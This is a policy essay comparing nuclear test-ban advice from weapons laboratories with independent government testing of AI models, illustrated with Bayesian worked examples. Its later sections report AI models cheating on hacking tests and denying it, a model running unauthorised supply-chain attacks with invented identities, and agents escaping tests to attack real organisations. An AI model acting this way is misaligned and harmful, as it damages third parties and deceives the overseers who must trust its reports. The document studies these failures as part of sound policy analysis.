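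Agnew later told Mulkin, in *The View from San Diego*, that he and Batzel met Carter for almost two hours and "turned Carter around" so that he did not introduce the ban. But the negotiations continued. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, was Carter's chief negotiator for the last two years of the presidency, and the State Department's *Comprehensive Test Ban; Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* lists papers on the test ban as late as July 1980. The National Security Archive attributes the talks' failure partly to the collapse of relations with the Soviet Union and to opposition from the Joint Chiefs.

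The proposed test ban shrank from permanent to five years and then to three while the laboratory directors and their allies were objecting to it. Concerns among Carter's officials about getting a treaty through the Senate also influenced the change. But the directors' opinion gave the Joint Chiefs a technical argument that few people in the discussions were qualified to contest.

On 15 August 1978, Norris Bradbury, a former director of Los Alamos, wrote to President Carter with Carson Mark, who had led the laboratory's theoretical work, and Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. They argued that inspections and non-nuclear tests could keep the stockpile reliable. All three knew the weapons and none had a laboratory to run, but by the time they wrote, the laboratory directors had already seen the president.

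The dispute lasted into the 1980s. A Livermore physicist pointed out in Physics Today (1983) that the same people judged the reliability of old weapons and developed new ones. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) gave Livermore's official case for testing. Ray Kidder, who also worked at Livermore, reviewed a decade of test results in *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) and concluded that the existing stockpile deserved a high degree of confidence. An outsider without clearance could not have checked the laboratory's claims this way.

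Agnew believed that laboratory scientists had credibility because "you have nothing personal to gain". When he later ran a reactor company, he found officials more suspicious of him. He was right that laboratory directors would not get rich from a test, but their institutions would shrink without testing. Laboratory advice also sometimes favoured more restrictions on weapons. By his account, Agnew helped persuade President Kennedy to put electronic locks on American warheads over the objections of the armed forces, which wanted full control of them.

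### JASON and the decision of 1995

A 1992 law halted American nuclear tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 tests before the end of September 1996 to fix specific safety and reliability problems. The weapons laboratories had to recommend whether any of these tests were necessary, according to Arms Control Today's *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). In July 1993, President Clinton extended the moratorium and asked for ways other than testing to maintain confidence in the weapons.

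The laboratories were under pressure by then. Mother Jones' *Bomb Tribe* (1995) describes shrinking staff and budgets, and treaties that would cut the 1993 stockpile of 16,750 warheads by nearly half. A permanent test ban would also have taken away their main experiment.

The remaining technical question was whether a treaty should permit very small explosions. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States and Britain at first favoured exempting "hydronuclear" tests, which release very little nuclear energy. Supporters hoped such tests would reveal faults in ageing warheads and give designers some practice.

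The Energy Department put the question to JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government on classified problems. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) assessed how much tests of various sizes would add to confidence in each type of weapon that the United States planned to keep. Four of the 14 authors had designed or engineered weapons at the laboratories, so the group did not have to rely on the current directors to explain how a warhead works.

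JASON concluded that the United States could have high confidence in these weapons. It also found that tests too small to start boosting would have limited value. Boosting, in which a little fusion fuel makes the first stage of a warhead much more powerful, was the process designers most needed to check.

JASON finished its summary on 3 August 1995. The next morning a senator read an excerpt aloud to support spending $50 million on hydronuclear tests. According to Garwin, a JASON member, the excerpt was out of context. His account, on a Federation of American Scientists site, says the Energy Department then made the full text public by giving it to Senator James Exon, who had helped write the 1992 law. Other senators could then see what the excerpt had left out.

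On 11 August Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. JASON's report cannot have been the only reason. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) also mentions long negotiations among agencies and with other countries, and the French decision to resume testing. The assurance it quotes from the announcement came from the energy secretary and the laboratory directors, not from JASON. JASON's independent study probably mattered most by weakening the technical case for small tests, which gave the directors less reason to insist on them.

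Clinton also said that if the defence and energy secretaries could no longer certify a weapon they considered critical, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test. The Senate still refused to ratify the treaty in 1999. Henry Kissinger, Brent Scowcroft and John Deutch, who had all held senior security posts, warned that the substitute for testing was not yet mature enough to judge. Reis and colleagues concede that this scepticism was arguably justified at the time.

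### How the bargain paid for supercomputers

The laboratories had helped design the substitute for nuclear testing, the Stockpile Stewardship Program. Victor Reis, who ran the Energy Department's weapons programmes, chaired the planning team. Its other six original members came from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, two from each. The team recommended a large new research facility and a dedicated high-performance computer for each laboratory. The plan would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme it replaced.

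Computers were essential because scientists would have to calculate what they could no longer observe. The planners wanted machines 10,000 times as fast as the best of 1993 within about ten years, because they thought the last designers with testing experience would retire by then. Computer speeds were expected to double every 18 months, which would make machines only about 100 times as fast in ten years. To meet the goal, speeds had to double every nine months.

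The Energy Department therefore created the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) and paid computer makers to develop massively parallel machines, which divide a calculation among thousands of processors. The laboratories took turns buying the newest and largest machine. NNSA's *ASC 25-year Accomplishments Report* (2022) says success was "far from certain", but the programme reached its goal of 100 teraflops (10¹⁴ FLOP per second). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reflections on HPC at LLNL* traces the series from ASCI White in 2000 to El Capitan, whose speed is about 18,000 times that goal.

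The Department of Energy's *Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) Program Plan* describes the zero-yield ban as "only possible because of" stewardship. In effect, the laboratories gave up testing and received computers, research facilities and a secure budget. That doesn't prove the directors backed the ban in exchange for these benefits, since a ban without any replacement for testing would have been riskier. But they had much less to lose by supporting a ban in 1995 than Agnew and Batzel had in 1978.

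The new tools had mixed results. When Livermore planned the National Ignition Facility, its giant fusion laser, the best simulations indicated that it could ignite a fuel capsule. Experiments failed for years, partly because tiny flaws disturbed the capsules far more than scientists had expected, and Livermore did not achieve ignition until December 2022. The failures showed the risk of trusting a simulation before checking it against an experiment.

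Scientists had feared that as plutonium aged, helium bubbles would join up and weaken the metal. Los Alamos and Livermore found no sign of this and estimated in 2006 that most plutonium cores would last at least 85 years. The result weakened the case for quickly building new cores, which would have brought the laboratories work. However, the scientists still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when explosives compress it.

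### The annual assessment and the rival laboratory

The directors of the three weapons laboratories must report every year on whether each type of weapon in their laboratory's charge is safe and reliable, and whether resolving any problem requires a nuclear test. The military commander of the nuclear forces gives a separate assessment. Under a 2002 law, the defence and energy secretaries must pass these reports to the president unchanged, though they can add comments.

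The same law requires each director to have a "red team", which includes experts from the other two laboratories, challenge the assessment before the director signs it. Los Alamos and Livermore also examine each other's warheads in more depth, each using its own simulation programs. Their designers competed fiercely during the Cold War and have little reason to overlook each other's mistakes.

This check is limited because both laboratories depend on the same agency for money and rely on records of the same old tests, so neither is well placed to notice an error that they share. JASON's reviews help because its members don't run a weapons programme, although they also work for the government and see secret data only with its permission.

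By 2016, according to Reis and colleagues, every annual assessment had ended with the two secretaries certifying the stockpile. The directors could have said each year that they needed a test, and their predecessors had insisted in 1978 that they could not do without testing. The earlier directors may have exaggerated, or they may have been right about the tools they had, and stewardship later filled the gap. It isn't possible to tell which from the record, because the government never tried to maintain the stockpile for decades with neither tests nor the new programme.

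### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The government owned every American warhead in these disputes, the test site and the records of more than 1,000 explosions, and it decided who could see those records. When JASON needed secret data, the Energy Department could supply it, and no company could refuse or send an older version. An AI company owns its model, knows more than anyone else about how it was trained and makes money by selling it. Officials who seek advice on AI therefore have to allow for a commercial interest that was absent from the test-ban debates, as well as any interest the government's own scientists may have.

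The weapons also changed slowly, so scientists could study the same few types for decades. They knew that failure meant a warhead not exploding as designed or exploding by accident. AI developers often replace a model within months, so an annual assessment could be out of date before it reached the president.

The weapons laboratories' interest in testing was easy to identify, because a ban threatened their main work. A laboratory that advises on AI could have competing interests. It might exaggerate a danger to win money for more evaluations, or play it down to keep the computing that an AI company donates.

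## Whether independent findings would change official judgments of AI risk

A test of an AI model can change policy only if someone runs it, it detects the danger, and the finding reaches an official who can act on it. That official then has to believe the finding and decide that the danger outweighs the drawbacks of acting. American presidents faced the same problem when they considered a ban on nuclear tests, and much of their difficulty came at these last two steps.

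Independence from AI companies helps more at some steps than at others:

| Step | What independence adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Running the test | The tester chooses the questions, including ones the company would rather avoid | Access to the model, if it is closed |
| Detecting the danger | The tester has no commercial reason to stop looking | Skill, time and deep access |
| Reaching an official | The tester can brief ministers without going through the company | The right to publish, if an agreement restricts it |
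| Being believed | The tester earns nothing from a reassuring answer | Protection against the tester's own interests and mistakes |
| Outweighing the cost | Very little | A willingness to pay the political price |

Strengthening one of the five steps between a real danger and action has a limited effect. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 80% of the time once the previous ones have. About 33% of real dangers would then lead to action. If independence made officials believe every finding, the figure would rise only to about 41%.

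Acting on an independent finding can be easy when the decision is the company's. In 2025 the US government's testing centre found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take over the computers it was using in about half of attempts. OpenAI had good reason to fix such flaws, because repairs are cheap and a hacked product is embarrassing, but delaying a model for six months would cost it far more.

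### A worked example

The value of a finding depends on how often the tester would report the same thing about a harmless model. Suppose an official believes there is a 5% chance that a new model is hazardous. The official can update this estimate with Bayes' rule:

new estimate = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

Here p is the old estimate, a is the chance of getting this report if the model is hazardous, and b is the chance if the model is harmless. All the numbers are illustrative.

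Suppose the company would report that its model is safe in 80% of hazardous cases and 95% of harmless ones. A "safe" report then gives

0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 4%.

An independent laboratory raises an alarm in 70% of hazardous cases and 10% of harmless ones. If the official hears only the laboratory's alarm, the estimate becomes

0.05 × 0.70 / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 27%.

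| Report | Chance if hazardous | Chance if harmless | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports "safe" | 80% | 95% | 4% |
| Company reports a danger | 20% | 5% | 17% |
| Laboratory raises no alarm | 30% | 90% | 2% |
| Laboratory raises an alarm | 70% | 10% | 27% |

The company's reassurance is almost no evidence that a model is safe, because the company would usually say the same about a dangerous one. If the official hears this reassurance and then the laboratory's alarm, the official's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous should be about 24%, provided that the company and the laboratory make unrelated mistakes.

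Even after the alarm, the model is probably harmless. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be hazardous and 950 harmless. The test would set off alarms for 35 of the hazardous models and 95 of the harmless ones, so only 35 of the 130 alarms would be correct. If the laboratory could cut false alarms from 10% to 2% by checking its results, without missing more hazards, the probability that a model with an alarm is hazardous would rise to 65%. This is a good reason to give testers more than the 30 days allowed under Executive Order 14409, the voluntary American scheme for examining new models.

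Whether the official acts depends on how the loss from delay compares with the possible harm. A simple rule is to delay a model's release if the chance of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the loss from delay. If that loss is a tenth the size of the harm, the threshold is a 10% chance of harm, and the laboratory's alarm changes the decision. If the loss is half the size of the harm, the threshold is 50%, and the official allows the release despite the alarm.

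With a threshold of 3%, the official would already have delayed the model at 5%. The alarm therefore changes the decision only if the threshold lies between 5% and 27%. At the 3% threshold, a clean result from the laboratory would be enough to release the model, while the company's reassurance would not, so independent testing can also help a company by clearing a harmless model.

Scientists can estimate the chance of harm and sometimes its size, but they have no special authority to decide how much revenue, medical progress or lead over China the country should give up to avoid it. The threshold for acting is therefore a political choice, and two officials who both believe the 27% estimate can still disagree about whether to act.

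### What British government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best existing test of what a public evaluator can achieve. The British government set it up in 2023. AISI's own technical staff examine the leading companies' models for risks of misuse and loss of control.

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.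 But it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, which also pointed to a real advance.

AISI cautioned that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that AISI could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models because it had run the same kinds of test since 2023. A company can compare a new model with its own older ones, but it seldom has the same access to its competitors' models.

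Later tests examined whether models stay within their instructions. In July, AISI reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it.

In September AISI published a more worrying result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testers gave it a simulated security task and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which a hacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a complete attack on targets outside the task in 29.2% of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers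 and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

The 29.2% rate may overstate how often Astra disobeyed. Astra often asked for permission first, and it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. But it still carried out occasional attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to allow only the listed local systems. Astra may also have detected that the targets were simulated, which AISI calls the test's main limitation. The difference between the models is therefore better evidence than the exact rate, although the models may also differ in how readily they detect a simulation.

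By December, AISI had a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. The testers had spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it completed. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

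Part of this success came from a mistake in the test. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI accidentally gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start, though no passwords. The result is therefore better evidence of what they can do once inside a network than of whether they could have broken in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so there was still a large difference between the generations.

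### What AISI needed from the companies

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and used versions with the cyber filters switched off, which only OpenAI could provide. AISI could decide what to test and how to interpret the results, but the tests would have been much less informative without OpenAI's help.

This access is voluntary. In August 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States that could examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Within two months he announced that AISI had resumed such testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using these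 models. If so, AISI had the skills, the money and the companies' cooperation, but still lost access because a foreign government objected.

An American national laboratory would not face that risk, but it would depend on the same goodwill from companies and on the US president. Companies can also limit what the public learns. Liam Byrne, an MP whose committee had just reported on AI safety, told the prime minister in November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. The transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

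An independent tester can still be careless. AISI had an accident in 2026 when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with a live internet connection. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to OpenAI, AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and work more like human attackers.

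The accident was embarrassing for AISI, which advises companies on safe testing. But AISI disclosed it and later published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved that way, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Officials who read the incident report learned something about the models that no simulation could have established as firmly.

### What British ministers did

AISI's findings reached ministers, but for most of 2026 they had little visible effect on the law. In August Narayan said that Britain might legislate if its voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. The government's AI update of 7 September still listed no bill on frontier AI. That month Mondaq's review *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no movement towards one under Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. The government had also rejected a "kill switch" to shut down a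 model in an emergency, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new AI bill.

In October Narayan promised to use frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems and to consider adding AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill mainly covers essential services and the firms that run their computers. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that even a duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims.

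The tone changed sharply when AISI wrote to Burnham on 29 November, after a cyberattack had shut down some online services of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The next day he read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs. AISI believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

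AISI shared the Zero Energy results with Burnham before he spoke, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, and published them the day after. He called for human control of AI at every level, openness from developers, checks by independent experts, and efforts to keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them. He suggested the experts could be "embedded within the AI labs". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. The only legislation it announced was the cyber bill. The recent budget had provided £500 million for testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

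It is hard to tell how much of the change was due to AISI. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (The Week, 2026) quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who says it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Burnham told MPs he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, so the attack can't explain everything. He credited AISI, other leaders and the companies, and said even the companies were worried about the lack of guardrails. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier.

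The timing suggests that the DWP attack did more than AISI's tests to make the subject urgent. AISI had published alarming results in April, July and September, but the prime minister's public warning came within about a week of the attack. Still, AISI had an explanation ready when he needed one. Investigators did not know who was behind the attack, but Burnham judged from its speed and nature that AI tools had helped. Without government testers, he would have had to ask the companies whether their models could help with such an attack.

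The measures that followed fit the worked example. An official needs little evidence to approve repairs to government systems, a committee, a review or more money for testing, because these are useful even if the AI threat turns out to be exaggerated. Forcing developers to submit their models, or to delay them, would mean a dispute with some of the world's richest companies and possibly with Washington. British ministers had much better evidence in December than in January, but they had not imposed either requirement.

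### The American response to the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were responsible. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, told his staff to "remember this moment as the first true AI safety incident".

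The attack is a useful test of whether officials need independent evidence, because the victim supplied the basic facts and the company responsible agreed with them, so nobody had to trust a simulation or a forecast. Anthropic then reviewed its own hacking tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. It attributed this to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner that had left the models connected to the internet, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

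The companies also warned about what they were building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. In OpenAI's tests, the model had combined several previously unknown flaws to take full control of a well-protected operating system. A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned that not observing failures does not show that the model is reliable. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who works on making its models behave as intended, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

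President Trump answered calls for controls that September by saying that AI needs no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Two weeks later his administration obtained the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Under one commitment, each company will announce how it plans to stop its models from getting into other computers, the kind of failure that occurred at Hugging Face. The administration therefore did respond, but it chose a measure that the companies could accept and that carried no penalties.

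Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had the same facts as the White House but concluded that much stronger measures were needed. They proposed banning the development of artificial superintelligence and pausing AI development more generally until the country had safety rules.

Officials also disagreed about whether to trust Anthropic. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic" because it had "done what we asked", while a senior Pentagon official still called the company a supply-chain risk. Both remarks appear in *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog that quotes Lutnick from an Axios interview. The Pentagon's complaint went back to Anthropic's limits on military use. Neither that complaint nor Lutnick's reason, as quoted there, concerned how the company's models behave, so a better test would not have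 settled the disagreement.

Lack of evidence was therefore not the main obstacle to a stronger response to the Hugging Face attack itself. It was a bigger obstacle to judging whether the attack was a freak result of one badly designed test or whether the next model would do the same thing more often. AISI addressed that question in September by using earlier incidents to design its simulations, and found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the older models. It published this finding the day before the companies signed the accord.

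American officials could read that study for free. A national laboratory would have to offer something more to change their minds, such as access to classified data or answers to their own questions. They might also trust an American institution more than a foreign one. The government's existing testing centre, CAISI, could do some of this work if it had more money.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, their guardrails interfered, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. A national laboratory with its own copy of a capable model could investigate an attack without worrying that the model would refuse to examine malicious code.

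### Whether distrust of companies is the obstacle

Officials can easily dismiss a company's warning that its model is dangerously powerful, because the warning also advertises the model and any strict rules that result might burden smaller competitors more. In the worked example, a company's warning raises the official's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to 17%. If the official suspects that the company would issue the same warning about 15% of harmless models, the estimate rises only to about 7%.

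The best argument for independent testers is that their findings could change official judgments of AI risk, and several people make versions of it. Stephenson Harwood says governments disagreed about Mythos Preview but agreed that they needed independent verification. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the American process for judging models lacks credibility without outside validation. Narayan said AISI's first report on AI trends put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of the government's thinking.

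Burnham's statement gives the argument some support. He told MPs that AISI was "really helping us in this particular moment". He could quote AISI, a public body that sells no models, so an MP who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating would have needed a different reason to object to it.

Independent evidence removes one excuse for inaction but leaves others, including the caveats that honest testers supply. When AISI reported the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that they "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him urging organisations to strengthen their defences. He was right on both counts, but an official who didn't want to act could quote only the caveat.

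### Whether priorities and rivalry with China matter more

The opposing view is that officials already know enough but care more about other goals. The Associated Press contrasts Burnham's warning with President Trump's policy of treating victory over China in AI as a top economic and security priority. On this view, a laboratory could prove that a model was hazardous and the president might still conclude that slowing down was worse. The different reactions in London and Washington seem to support this, since both had access to AISI's findings.

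They support it only in part. Britain has fewer leading AI companies than the United States, so it would lose less by slowing them down. By early December, neither national government had required developers to submit their models for testing, despite their difference in tone. The American administration had taken one of the strongest measures of the year when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A government that wants to win the AI race can still stop a particular model if it sees an immediate threat to its own security.

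Evidence can also change how officials see the race. AISI found in July that two leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap for open models had been six to ten months. Officials can use this gap to estimate how much of a lead a delay would lose. Holding back one model for a month would use up only part of it, while a year's pause might lose all of it. The finding also shows that restricting American companies won't keep a dangerous skill out of circulation for long, which is an argument for spending the time before it spreads on defence.

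Independent testers can therefore help officials estimate and compare the chance of harm and the burden of preventing it, but they can't make a president value safety more than winning. Their findings would matter most to undecided officials and to legislators who need better evidence than a company's word when they challenge the president's policy.

### Misuse and loss of control

The national laboratories' expertise would improve official judgements of some dangers much more than others. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, argue that the mission gives the government a chance to build the capacity to oversee AI in science. Their main example is biology, where the same tools that speed up drug research might help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The laboratories are well suited to that problem because their scientists know the subject.

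That knowledge doesn't help much in judging whether a model would deceive its operators. A test of whether a model can explain how to build a weapon gives about the same result whether or not the model would resist being shut down. In the worked example, a and b would be equal, and the official's estimate of that danger would stay at 5%.

A laboratory's success in assessing misuse risks could even mislead officials. If the energy secretary received an excellent report every year on nuclear and biological risks but nothing on loss of control, he might take the omission as reassurance. The laboratories could avoid this by stating which dangers they had not tested for, and CAISI could do the same in its published reports.

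AISI's record shows that the gap in American testing is avoidable. In 2026 its staff ran the Astra simulations, tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and tried to defeat the systems that companies use to monitor their own models. It could do this because it had specialists in those subjects and permission to work on them. A national laboratory could hire similar specialists, though its experience with warheads would give it no advantage.

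AISI's Astra simulations looked for failures that resembled earlier incidents, and AISI calls finding entirely new kinds of failure an urgent and open question. Because nobody has a complete list of possible failures, officials should treat an alarm about loss of control as more informative than a clean result.

### A laboratory that promotes AI

AI companies are the Energy Department's partners in the Genesis Mission, so a warning from its laboratories about a partner's model could hurt the department's own programme. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because of a similar conflict of interest, since the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

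Suppose a laboratory that wants AI to succeed raises alarms about only 40% of hazardous models and 2% of harmless ones. If an official initially saw a 5% chance that a model was hazardous, an alarm would raise that estimate to 51%, because an alarm is more convincing from a laboratory reluctant to raise one. But the laboratory would miss most hazardous models, and if it raised no alarm, the estimate would fall only to about 3%.

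A department could also introduce the bias when it presents its testers' work. In December 2025 the British government introduced AISI's first trends report by saying that safeguards were improving. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* then acknowledged that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they had examined. Both statements were true, but a minister who read only the first would have formed too favourable an impression. The report itself was not intended to recommend policies.

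Publishing the testers' findings in their own words would reduce this risk. A laboratory might also have the opposite bias and exaggerate dangers to win larger budgets, but it would soon lose most of its influence. If officials came to believe that it raised alarms about 40% of harmless models for this reason, an alarm would move their estimate only from 5% to about 8%.

### The danger of a government frontier model

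Some people think it would be safest if nobody built more powerful systems, and their reasoning also applies to a government programme. In September 2026, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, drafted by the campaigning nonprofit ControlAI. The bill defines such a system by its ability to defeat or get around human authorities and so damage national security. A model that could do this would be just as dangerous in a national laboratory as in a company.

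A state that trained its own frontier model would add another competitor to the race and another set of weights for spies to steal. Rival governments might also assume that the project was military, especially if it took place at a laboratory that designs nuclear warheads. The project's scientists might find it harder to recommend a pause, because it would apply to their own work.

A national laboratory that trained its own model would have real advantages for research. It has no customers to satisfy and long experience of guarding secrets, and it could examine the model at every stage of training, which no outside tester can do without a company's permission. But AISI reached its findings on Mythos Preview and Astra without a frontier model of its own.

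AISI's accident shows that testing can also be dangerous. The agents attacked real organisations from AISI's computers during what the institute regarded as a routine evaluation. A national laboratory that switched off a model's filters would need to control its internet connection at least as carefully as it protects its secrets.
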